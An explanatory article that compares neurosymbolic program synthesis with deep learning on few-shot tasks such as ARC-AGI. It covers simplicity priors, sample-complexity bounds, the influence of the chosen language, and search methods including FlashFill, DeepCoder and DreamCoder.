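# Neurosymbolic program synthesis and deep learning compared: learning from few examples and interpretability

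## What is the difference between learning a program and training a network?

Neurosymbolic program synthesis is a branch of machine learning that learns a rule from data by finding a computer program that carries it out. It uses neural networks to guide the search, as parts of the finished program, or both. Deep learning, the branch behind most of today's AI, instead adjusts the weights of a neural network, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Both the program and the trained network turn inputs into outputs, but the program is text in a programming language, while the network is a very long list of numbers.

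The choice between a program and a network matters most when examples are scarce. In a few-shot task, a learner gets a few examples of a rule, typically two to ten, and has to apply the rule to a new case. An office worker who sees two dates reformatted, such as 2024-11-03 to "3 November 2024", can usually do the rest of the column. Most neural networks need far more examples to learn a task from scratch, so some researchers think programs are better suited to few-shot tasks.

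### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Much of the research on this question uses a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has at least two demonstration pairs, with a median of three. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and one hidden rule turns every input into its output. A grid is a rectangle of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to construct its output. An answer with even one wrong cell gets no credit, as Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field.

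Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little with new ones, and official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep secret. Solving a puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, the grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry that children have by about the age of four.

ARC-AGI now has three versions. The timings for people come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions.

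| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026, after a preview in July 2025 |
| Form | Grid pairs | Grid pairs | Turn-based games |
| Grid | Up to 30×30, 10 colours | Up to 30×30, 10 colours | 64×64, 16 colours |
| Typical time for a person | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Score | Share of outputs exactly right | Share of outputs exactly right | Number of actions, compared with people's |

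Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, and a computer with enough time could solve many of them by trying combinations of operations. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but according to Vahdati and colleagues, its tasks require several steps that each depend on the one before. They also describe rules that change with context and symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. Tables in such papers usually give human performance as 100%, which is the result for a panel. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but the average individual scored about 60%.

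ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to act to discover both the rules and how to win. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the player's, so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%. Leading models scored below 1% at the launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% by September 2026, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Programs and networks are easiest to compare on the two older versions, where each task is to learn a single rule for turning one grid into another.

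### One rule as a program

Take the rule "turn every non-black cell green, then shift everything right by one". It comes from a controlled experiment by Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*. Here is a small demonstration pair, with 0 for black, 3 for green and other digits for other colours:

```
input        output
0 2 0        0 0 3
5 0 0        0 3 0
0 0 1        0 0 0
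```

The cell in the bottom right corner turns green and then falls off the edge. Suppose the new input is this one:

```
4 0 0
0 8 0
6 6 0
```

A program for the rule needs a language to be written in. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language whose built-in operations suit one kind of task. In a DSL for grids that has operations for recolouring and shifting, the rule takes two instructions:

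```
a = recolour(input, non_black, green)
b = shift(a, right, 1)
return b
```

An interpreter, software that carries out a program one instruction at a time, then runs the program on the new grid. Recolouring changes the rows to 3 0 0, then 0 3 0, then 3 3 0. Shifting changes them to 0 3 0, then 0 0 3, then 0 3 3, which is the right answer. The same program would work on a 30 by 30 grid, or on a grid with colours that weren't in any demonstration.

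The learner has to find those lines itself through program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Here the specification is the set of demonstration pairs. The synthesiser generates a candidate program, the interpreter runs it on each demonstration input, and the synthesiser compares the result with the demonstration output. Recolouring alone fails because the green cells end up in the wrong columns. Shifting and then recolouring succeeds, as does the reverse, because the order of the two operations doesn't matter.

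A wrong candidate can also fit the demonstration. A program that turns only red, grey and blue cells green (2, 5 and 1 in the demonstration) and then shifts the grid reproduces the pair above, but it fails on the new input, whose colours are 4, 8 and 6. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted all the demonstrations still gave a wrong output for the new input. More demonstrations would expose some of these wrong programs, but few-shot tasks provide only a few.

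A program's length depends on the DSL. Ouellette's language has no single operation for recolouring, so this step takes four instructions. The program compares each cell's colour with black to get a list of true and false values; replaces "true" with black and "false" with the new colour; deletes the true/false list from memory; and writes the new colours into the grid. Read row by row, the demonstration input 0 2 0 5 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 3 0 3 0 0 0 0 3. Small operations like these can express more rules than ready-made ones, but the programs are longer and therefore harder to find. Li and colleagues went further and replaced the DSL with Python, a general-purpose language that can in principle express any ARC rule.

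### The same rule in a network

A neural network that predicts the output grid directly gets the same pairs as a sequence of tokens, the units of text a language model processes. The sequence holds all the demonstration pairs, followed by the new input. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They wrote each cell as one token, the name of its colour, with a line break after each row, so the top row of the demonstration input is "Black Red Black".

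The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, largely multiplications by the weights and additions. The result is a probability for every possible next token. For the new input above, the first token of the right answer is "Black" and the second is "Green". The software adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the arithmetic for the next cell until the grid is complete. Li and colleagues built several grids at once and chose the most probable one at the end. No step produces a statement of the rule, so if the network shifts the grid correctly, the shift exists only as an effect of the weights on the numbers.

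Those weights come from earlier training, so most of the learning happens before the network is given the puzzle. Pretraining uses a large, general body of data, chosen without a particular task in mind; Llama's included a lot of source code. Li and colleagues then trained the model further on up to about 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles. For each puzzle, the training procedure changed the weights slightly to make the correct output grid more probable. (Formally, it minimised the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the puzzles.) The three demonstrations of a new task are then just input. Some systems also use them for a last round of training, known as test-time training, which changes the weights for that one task.

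### Induction, transduction and what counts as new

Researchers call the two approaches induction and transduction. Induction means finding an explicit function *f* such that *f*(*x*) = *y* for every example input *x* and output *y*, then computing *f* for the new input. Transduction means predicting the output for the new input directly, without constructing such a function.

A neural network can either write a program or predict the output directly, which is called transduction, so this distinction is not the same as "symbolic" versus "neural". Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same puzzles in both ways, once to write a Python function and once to produce the output grid. A program that fails on the demonstrations is certainly wrong, so the system can discard it and try another, though it may run out of time before finding one that fits. Transduction always produces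 a grid, but the system has no equivalent test for it. Li and colleagues therefore combined the two, using transduction whenever no program fitted the demonstrations. The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) gives another reason to combine them. From the time transduction first scored above zero, in late 2023, researchers noticed that it solved distinctly different tasks from program search.

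Any comparison also has to specify how new the test tasks are. A task is in-distribution if it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in kind, for example by combining known operations in a new way. Ouellette built his experiment around this distinction. His 14 training tasks included turning cells green, shifting a grid to the right, and several combinations of one of these with a flip. None combined recolouring with a shift, so the example rule, which does both, was out-of-distribution even though both operations appeared in training. Solving such a task by recombining familiar operations is called compositional generalisation.

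The boundary between tasks a network has trained on and tasks that are new to it is easier to draw in a laboratory than elsewhere. Many ARC systems add mirrored copies of puzzles to their training data. Mirroring "shift right" gives "shift left", so a task that Ouellette meant to be new was no longer new once he let a network train on such copies. Outsiders rarely know what data commercial models were trained on. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 was given grids of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that ARC material was well represented in its training data, so there is reason to be cautious about any claim that these puzzles were new to such a model.

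### From pure search to pure prediction

Systems use programs and networks in different proportions. AlexNot, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no network. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, using an evolutionary search and hand-written pattern-matchers.

Other systems keep the search but use a network to guide it. In Ouellette's GridCoder 2, a small network takes the grids produced so far as input and assigns a probability to each possible next instruction, and the search tries the most probable programs first. The finished program contains no neural part. Some other systems include networks in the program itself, and Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives HOUDINI and PROPEL as examples. HOUDINI combines small trained networks with ordinary programming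 constructs, so that a network can process an image while code handles the logic. PROPEL controls a machine or a simulated agent by adding a network's output to that of a short control program.

Language models that write code are closer to the neural end. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 competition in which several agents, all running on one open language model, write and test transformation programs in separate workspaces. A further stage inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. At the neural end, a network produces the answer directly. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned from the puzzles' own grid pairs, with no pretraining, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

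"Neurosymbolic" covers everything between the two ends: guided search, programs with neural parts, and language models that write code. Chaudhuri includes code-writing agents because they run their programs and use the results to decide what to write next. A model that writes one program and stops is a more borderline case. Methods at the neural end can also depend on programs. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict grids directly, but Python programs generated its training puzzles, so it was in effect learning to imitate code.

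### Two claims for programs

Chaudhuri's survey argues that learners which use programs can generalise better from few examples. A domain-specific language (DSL) excludes most conceivable rules before learning starts, and if its designers chose the operations well, the remaining rules are the plausible ones. A loop or a shift also works on a grid of any size, whereas a network may handle only sizes similar to those in its training data.

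An obvious objection is that the designers have then done part of the learning themselves, since a language that includes "recolour" and "shift" already contains most of the solution to the example puzzle. Chaudhuri accepts that building the right language for a domain is difficult and that an overly restrictive one can hinder learning. But a pretrained network also starts with a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training, so a fair test has to control for the prior knowledge built into each method, and many published comparisons do not.

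The other claim is that people can understand programs better. A reader who knows what each operation does can interpret a learned program by reading its code step by step. The claim seems hard to dispute for the two-instruction program above, because anyone can predict what it will do to a new grid and see that it ignores the original colours. It is much less clear for two hundred lines of machine-written Python, or for a program whose operations are themselves neural networks. Interpretability is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, which experiments can measure by testing how well a person can follow, predict and check what a learned model does.

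## Why might a short program generalise from three examples?

A few examples never determine a rule by themselves, because infinitely many programs fit those examples and differ on other inputs. A learner therefore has to favour some programs before it sees any data. The theoretical case for program synthesis is that the learner should favour short ones.

### The prior and the posterior

Bayes' rule ranks candidate programs by multiplying two numbers. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if the program is right. For a program without randomness, it is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. The prior is the program's probability before any examples arrive. The product is proportional to the posterior, the program's probability once the examples are in:

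```
posterior  ∝  likelihood × prior,    where prior = 2^(−L)
```

Tossing a coin to choose each bit would produce a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the program's prior probability.

One of the two programs that fitted the recolour-and-shift puzzle applies to all non-black cells, and the other applies only to red, grey and blue ones. Suppose the recolouring operation takes a list of what to change, and each entry is one of ten equally probable choices, so an entry takes about 3.3 bits to encode. "Non-black" needs one entry and "red, grey, blue" needs three, so the second program is about 6.6 bits longer and its prior is a hundred times smaller. Their likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds are also a hundred to one in favour of the first program.

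There are more long programs than short ones, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. The prior, which favours short programs, roughly cancels this growth. Without it, a learner that picked at random among the programs that fit the examples would nearly always pick a long and arbitrary one.

The same rule also has a form without probabilities, the minimum description length principle, which picks the program with the smallest total of its own length and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which follows this principle, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Its hand-written pattern-matchers also contain considerable knowledge about grids, so the score isn't due to compression alone.

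### How many examples does a guarantee take?

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved that a short program which fits enough examples is probably close to right. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give a version that works with any prior. With the prior 2^(−L), an L-bit program that fits all m examples satisfies this bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

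```
error  ≤  (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

The error is the share of new inputs for which the program gives the wrong output. The examples and the new inputs must be independent random draws from the same source.

A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Because many wrong programs could pass by chance, each is given a share δ × 2^(−L) of the permitted risk δ. These shares add up to at most δ in a suitable encoding. Setting e^(−εm) equal to a program's share and solving for ε gives the bound.

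For a 40-bit program and δ = 0.05, L ln 2 is 27.7 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so limiting the error to 0.1 takes 30.7 / 0.1, or about 307 examples. With three examples the formula gives a limit of 10.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Three examples would be too few even for a shorter program. If L were zero, meaning that the learner had settled on a single program in advance, the same limit of 0.1 would still take 30 examples.

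Practical synthesisers have the same problem. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) applies the 1987 result to text-editing tasks like those in spreadsheets. After each example, it estimates how many programs still fit and calculates how many more examples it needs. To be 98% sure of an error below 5%, it used an average of about 197 examples on one set of tasks and 357 on another. On the first set, the synthesiser found the correct program in 34% of runs with four random examples per task and in 94% with the full number. On the second set, a different synthesiser found it in 68% of runs with four examples and in 90% with the full number.

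### Why three can be enough anyway

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for wrong programs that pass almost every test. Most wrong programs are much less accurate than that, and one example with a detailed output is enough to rule them out. A 3 by 3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so a program that gets all nine cells right is unlikely to have done so by luck.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, putting commas between the first four words of a string, a few examples ruled out most of the candidate programs. About 10^42 programs fitted the first example, about 10^20 fitted the first two, about 10^12 the first three and 304,128 the first four. After twelve examples 18 programs were left, but certifying the answer required another 137 examples.

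Chan and Cotterell put this in a formula. Suppose the target program has prior probability p, and each answer carries at least γ bits of information. An answer carries many bits if even the most expected output was improbable. Then one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the posterior after at most this many examples, rounding the fraction down:

```
log2(1/(2p)) / γ  +  1
```

For a 40-bit program, answers that each provide one bit of information give a limit of 40 examples. Three examples are enough if each answer provides about 13.3 bits. If a better language shortens the same program to 20 bits, each answer needs to provide only about 6.7 bits. Prior knowledge and detailed outputs together account for the difference between three examples and 307.

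The formula has two weaknesses. A wrong group can win if it fits every example and has a larger prior than the target. The answers may also carry little information. In Chan and Cotterell's tests on Python functions, their best method for choosing inputs got only 0.70 to 0.99 guaranteed bits per answer, because the most expected output usually had a probability of at least a half. ARC demonstrations are probably more informative than random examples, since a person designed them to make the rule clear, but because of that design they don't meet the conditions of the 1987 result.

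### Longer inputs, and rules that fit but are wrong

The advantage of programs on inputs of unfamiliar size comes from loops and variables. This program reports whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, a property known as parity:

```
total = 0
for bit in input:
    total = total + bit
return total is odd
```

The loop runs once per bit, whether there are ten bits or ten thousand, and `total` keeps the count. Chaudhuri describes such programs as generalising "by construction". In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on several rules of this kind, giving each method 200 examples of length 10 and then inputs of up to length 100. The accuracy of networks trained from scratch fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. When a language model proposed Python programs and a separate check selected the best one, the results stayed accurate,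 and for some rules the programs worked at any length.

A loop extends a rule to new inputs whether or not the rule is right. In the comma task, the first "word" in each of the first two examples was two characters long, so the synthesiser produced a program that always takes the first two characters. That program runs on any string but gives the wrong output for most. The synthesiser was still returning wrong programs after nine examples.

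The shortest program can be wrong too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an example with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, and one of the shortest programs that fits both is "true if x is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so that program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would have got it right. According to Chollet, the shortest program that fits past data drops any information it doesn't need to fit that data, and some of that information may matter later.

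A Bayesian can reply that the learner shouldn't have relied on a single program. Many cut-off points between −0.75 and 0.15 fit the first two labels, and a weighted vote among them would have shown how uncertain the case was. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed such a vote over every program a computer could run. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the resulting predictions eventually become accurate for any pattern a computer could generate, but no computer can calculate them exactly.

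### How much of the answer is in the language?

The most serious objection to this argument is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A contrived language could have a single word for "red, grey and blue" but none for "non-black", which would take nine entries to list. The wrong program for the puzzle would then be shorter, and the same mathematics would favour it.

The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the length of that interpreter. This fixed addition hardly matters for very long data, but an interpreter of several thousand bits matters far more than a 40-bit rule. Sterkenburg points out that for any one sequence, the gap between two languages can be arbitrarily large.

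Sterkenburg also doubts that brevity makes Solomonoff's predictor reliable. To succeed in the long run, the predictor only needs every computable hypothesis to start with some positive weight, and weights unrelated to program length can meet that condition. After three examples, however, the starting weights still determine nearly all of the predictor's behaviour, so the right language matters far more for a few-shot learner than for one with plenty of data.

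In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) show how much the choice of language can matter. They ran five synthesisers on 180 software verification problems, using six languages that ranged from simple tests of equality to full integer arithmetic. As the language grew, every synthesiser began to fail on problems it had solved in a smaller one. One of them lost 21 problems when the language gained multiplication by a constant. On one problem, another synthesiser found no solution in the smallest language, needed 19 rounds of guessing and correction in a language of simple comparisons, and needed 88 in the largest language.

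Part of the trouble was that richer languages contain more programs to search. But 27% of the slower runs also took more rounds, and so needed more examples, because the richer language contained more wrong programs that fitted the examples. Padhi and colleagues also proved that, for any number of examples, a rich enough language contains a problem that the learner can't solve with that many, even if someone picks the most helpful ones.

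Supporters of program synthesis can reasonably reply that a designer's assumptions are at least open to inspection, since anyone can read the list of operations and object that "shift" was put there to solve the puzzle. They can also reply that the designer needn't write the whole language, because systems such as DreamCoder add operations that they find in programs for earlier tasks. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) notes that DreamCoder defines its prior relative to its current library, so each new operation changes which programs count as short. The prior knowledge then comes partly from earlier tasks, as in a trained network.

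### Networks have a bias towards simplicity too

Neural networks also favour simple functions, so the argument from short programs counts less heavily against them than it would if they treated all functions alike. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 such functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Functions whose list of 128 outputs compresses well came up far more often. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K measures how hard its list is to compress. This is close to the prior for programs.

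They then weakened this bias by drawing the networks' initial weights from a wider range. After training on 64 of the inputs, these networks made many more errors on the other 64 when the target was simple. A learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports a similar bias in untrained GPT models, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

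The bounds also apply to networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the size of a network's compressed file as its description length. Under the formula above, a network that compressed to one megabyte and fitted all its training data would need about 55 million examples for an error of 0.1. That is realistic for a model trained on a large part of the internet, but with only three grids the formula gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size.

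Earlier training changes this calculation, because the prior can be anything the learner had before the new examples arrived, including a network's existing weights. If a new rule requires only a small adjustment to those weights, its description is short even though the network is huge. Meta-learning aims for this by training on many small tasks to become better at learning the next one. CompressARC instead applies description length to a network that trains on a single puzzle. But a learned prior can also be badly wrong. When Chan and Cotterell used language models to supply the prior over Python programs, the candidate rated most probable was correct far less often than its probability implied.

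Wilson argues against ruling out hypotheses in advance, which is what a small DSL does. In his tests on curve fitting, a flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms did at least as well as a rigid simple curve, whatever the amount of data. This is a good argument against very narrow languages but not against programs in general, because a general-purpose language with a prior of 2^(−L) excludes no computable rule and only gives the complicated ones a lower probability.

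A short program may generalise from fewer examples than a network because the functions that are short as code may differ from those that are simple for a network. A loop takes the same few lines for any input size, whereas a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, needs more gates as the input grows. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) compares learners that always choose the shortest description that fits the examples. It proves that programs can need fewer examples than circuits, by a factor that grows at least linearly with input size. The proof ignores the time needed to find those descriptions.

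Parity is the standard example of a rule that is short to write as code but hard for networks to learn. Suppose the answer depends on whether ten particular bits out of a hundred contain an odd number of ones, and the learner doesn't know which ten. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, so naming the right one takes 44 bits, and by the Occam bound about 335 examples are enough. Singhal and colleagues proved that, for a simplified form of ordinary network training, the number of examples must grow with the square root of the number of sets. With 16-bit arithmetic, their lower limit here is only around 60 examples, so the experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. In the experiment, a network with 75 million weights learned 100,000 examples perfectly but scored 50.7% on new ones.

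In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking recovered the rule exactly from 200 examples by proposing programs with the help of tools. Smaller language models in the same role, without tools, scored about 50%. The success therefore depended on the model and its tools as well as on the use of programs. Every method failed on one rule, which depended on the output of SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Calling SHA-256 takes only a few lines of Python, so a rule can be short enough to learn from little data and still be practically impossible to find.

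### Judging skill against priors and experience

Both sides, then, can start with most of the answer. Chollet argued in 2019 that a high score therefore says little about how well a system learns, because unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets its developers "buy" as much skill as they like. He proposed to measure the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, each task contributes this amount:

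```
skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Chollet defines the terms in the denominator using the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system contains at the start. If the shortest solution takes 40 bits to write from scratch but only 10 when the system's built-in operations are available, the priors are 0.75. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured as a share of the same program. Generalisation difficulty is high when the shortest program that handles the training cases would need a lot of rewriting to handle the test cases, as with the cut-off at zero.

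Defining intelligence as efficient learning is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence amounts to no more than that. The comparison between programs and networks requires only the weaker claim that a score should count for less when the system started close to the answer.

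Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. In practice, Chollet advises listing the knowledge that a test assumes and comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He also recommends building Core Knowledge into AI systems, so a DSL with objects, counting and geometry is fair by his standard. It would be unfair to use a DSL whose author wrote its operations after studying the test puzzles, or a network trained on close copies of those puzzles.

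## How does a machine find the right program?

A short program may need only a few examples, but the synthesiser still has to find it. The obvious method is to try every program in turn, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A language with 34 operations has 34^8, or about 1.8 trillion, sequences of eight operations, not counting the choice of values each operation works on. A computer that tested a million sequences a second would need about three weeks to try them all, and 65 years to try all sequences of ten operations.

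The number 34 comes from the list-processing language that Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) designed for *DeepCoder*. The language has 15 functions, such as "sort" and "sum", and 19 small operations, such as "multiply by four", which some of the functions apply to the elements of a list. There are 45 million sequences of five items from 34, but the language has around ten billion five-line programs, because a line can combine a function with a small operation and can take any suitable value from an earlier line as an argument.

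### Enumeration and pruning

Enumeration means generating programs systematically, usually starting with the shortest. Chaudhuri describes two versions. A top-down search starts with an empty program and fills in the gaps according to the language's grammar. A bottom-up search starts with the smallest complete programs and combines them into larger ones:

```
pool = the inputs and constants
repeat:
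    for each operation and each choice of arguments from the pool:
        run it on every example
        if the results match the example outputs: return the program
        if no program in the pool gives the same results: add it to the pool
```

The last line prunes the search. In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, the two possible orders produce the same grids, so the search keeps only one and never builds the longer programs that start with the other. Flipping a grid twice gives back the input, so the search also drops that program and all its extensions. When several programs give the same outputs on the examples, the search keeps the first one it found. That is usually the shortest, so pruning favours short programs.

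A top-down search can't run unfinished programs normally, but it can sometimes work out what they could still produce. *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* (2020) gives the example of a drawing program that can build only columns of height one, when the target picture has columns of height two. The program will fail however the search fills the remaining gaps, so the search can drop it. In *Presynthesis* (2026), Dong, Wu and colleagues continue research on this kind of reasoning, aiming to scale up synthesis with finer-grained approximations of what programs do.

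Plain enumeration works well for very short programs. In Balog and colleagues' tests, an untrained search needed about a third of a second per task to solve 60% of the three-line problems. Solving the same share of five-line problems took 6,832 seconds per task, or nearly two hours, according to figures cited in Zohar and Wolf's *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018). Most entries in the first ARC contest, which closed in May 2020, also relied on intensive search. The best one solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, according to Bednarek and Krawiec's *Solving Abstract Reasoning Problems with Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis and Task Generation*.

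### FlashFill: many programs in one graph

Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature completes a column of text from a few examples. Its algorithm, which Gulwani (2011) published in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, handles huge numbers of programs without listing them one by one.

Suppose the user wants to turn "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". A basic program in Gulwani's language joins pieces of text, each of which is either fixed text or a copy of part of the input. There are 2,048 ways to cut the 12 characters of the output into pieces, and many ways to describe each copied piece. For example, 706 is both the second number in the input and the text between the first hyphen and the last.

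FlashFill represents all these programs as a graph. The graph has a node for each of the 13 positions before, between and after the characters of the output, and an edge from each node to every later node, which makes 78 edges. Each edge corresponds to one stretch of the output and holds the set of expressions that produce it. Any path from the first node to the last is a complete program. The sets are also compact, because the algorithm can describe the start and end of a copied piece separately. Fifty descriptions of the start and fifty of the end take 100 entries but represent 2,500 expressions.

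The algorithm builds such a graph for each example and keeps only what the graphs have in common. If the next example leaves "323-708-7700" unchanged, the algorithm discards the fixed text "425" but keeps "the first number in the input". If nothing remains, the examples need different programs, so FlashFill groups the examples that can share a program and looks for a test that separates the groups, such as whether the input contains a third number.

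Many programs usually fit the examples, so FlashFill ranks them. It prefers programs that have fewer pieces, copy text from the input instead of inserting fixed text, and find positions by a pattern instead of a character count. It also runs the programs that fit on the other rows of the spreadsheet and highlights any cell where their outputs differ. This check helps explain why FlashFill needs so few examples, when Wang and colleagues needed hundreds to guarantee a text-editing program. The user only needs correct answers for the rows in the spreadsheet, so it doesn't matter if two programs differ on other inputs.

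On more than 100 problems, mostly typical of Excel help forums, the algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds on average. No problem needed more than ten examples, and one round of interaction was usually enough if the user gave an example of each format at the start.

One of Gulwani's colleagues used FlashFill to pick out page counts for web links with "pictures" in their path. FlashFill's language had no operation for recognising that word, so the program it found tested whether the link contained six slashes. This worked because all the picture links in that spreadsheet had six slashes and no other links did. The program would have failed on a picture page stored one folder higher.

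The graph is so compact because a program can produce each piece of the output independently. For example, how it produces the area code doesn't affect how it produces the last four digits. Recolouring and shifting aren't independent, because each acts on the whole grid and changes the input to the next operation. Problems like that need another way to reduce the search.

### DeepCoder: trying likely operations first

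DeepCoder keeps an ordinary search but uses a neural network to change its order. One of Balog and colleagues' examples has this input and output:

```
input:   -17 -3 4 11 0 -5 -9 13 6 6 -8 11
output:  -12 -20 -32 -36 -68
```

The outputs are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order, which suggests that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the list. DeepCoder's network takes five such examples and gives each of the 34 operations a probability of appearing in the program. To train it, Balog and colleagues automatically generated programs in the same language, ran them on suitable inputs, and taught the network to predict the operations from the results.

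The search then starts with a small set of the most probable operations and tries every program that uses only those. If none fits, it adds the next most probable operation and tries again. Suppose the target has eight steps and needs only operations from the top ten. Ten operations give 10^8 sequences, about 18,000 times fewer than 34^8, and the failed searches with smaller sets add fewer than 10^8 more. If the network wrongly gives a low probability to an operation the program needs, the search takes longer but can still succeed.

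For three-line programs, this reduced the time needed to solve 60% of tasks from 0.86 seconds to 0.027 seconds. Across several search methods, it made the search between ten and a thousand times faster. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs directly, but it was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two lines. The examples favoured the method because they contained integers as large as 256, which give more clues than the small numbers people tend to choose. The language had no explicit loops and could express solutions to only the simplest programming-contest problems.

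### Running unfinished programs

DeepCoder makes its prediction once, before the search starts, whereas execution guidance runs the unfinished program after every step and uses the result to update the prediction. In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, the first step turns all the coloured cells green. The network then receives this intermediate grid and the target, and predicts only the next step. This is much easier than working out both operations at once, because the two grids now differ only by a shift of one column.

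Zohar and Wolf applied this idea to DeepCoder's language. Their network predicts the next line from the values computed so far, and the search follows the most probable continuations, widening its choice if they all fail. A second prediction picks out values that the program no longer needs, so that the network's fixed amount of memory doesn't fill up. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per task, the two methods solved these shares of the test problems:

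| Lines in the target program | DeepCoder | With execution guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.0% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 11.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 74.0% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 | 2.0% | 60.4% |

The DeepCoder column comes from Zohar and Wolf's own reimplementation, which was slower than the original, but that can't explain gaps this large. More importantly, a program counted as a solution if it fitted the given examples, even if it would have failed on new ones. For the longer targets, the search often found a shorter program than the one that generated the examples.

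*Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye and colleagues, 2019) added a network that estimates an unfinished program's chance of eventual success. The system keeps a population of partial programs. One network proposes the next line for each, an interpreter runs the result, and the added network evaluates it. The system then copies the promising programs and drops the others. One task was to reconstruct three-dimensional shapes with at least 90% overlap, where each line had about 1.3 million possible continuations. The system found programs of up to 19 lines, while the best version without one of these components reached three.

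Execution guidance works best when every unfinished program produces a result the network can use. Ellis and colleagues had to redesign their text-editing language to make this possible, and left loops and conditionals to future work. A half-written loop has no result yet, so *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* runs whatever parts can run and uses networks to approximate the rest. However, it needs a separate network for each operation, which makes it impractical for languages with many operations. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) uses a single network to approximate the whole state of the program. For ARC grids, each finished instruction gives a result, so GridCoder 2 can use the real intermediate values.

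### DreamCoder: extending the language

All these systems search for programs in a language that people designed. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a basic language and adds to it. It typically trains on 100 to 200 related tasks and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the waking phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the training tasks. A network takes the examples for a task and assigns probabilities to the operations in the current language. DreamCoder then tests programs from most to least probable and keeps up to five solutions per task.

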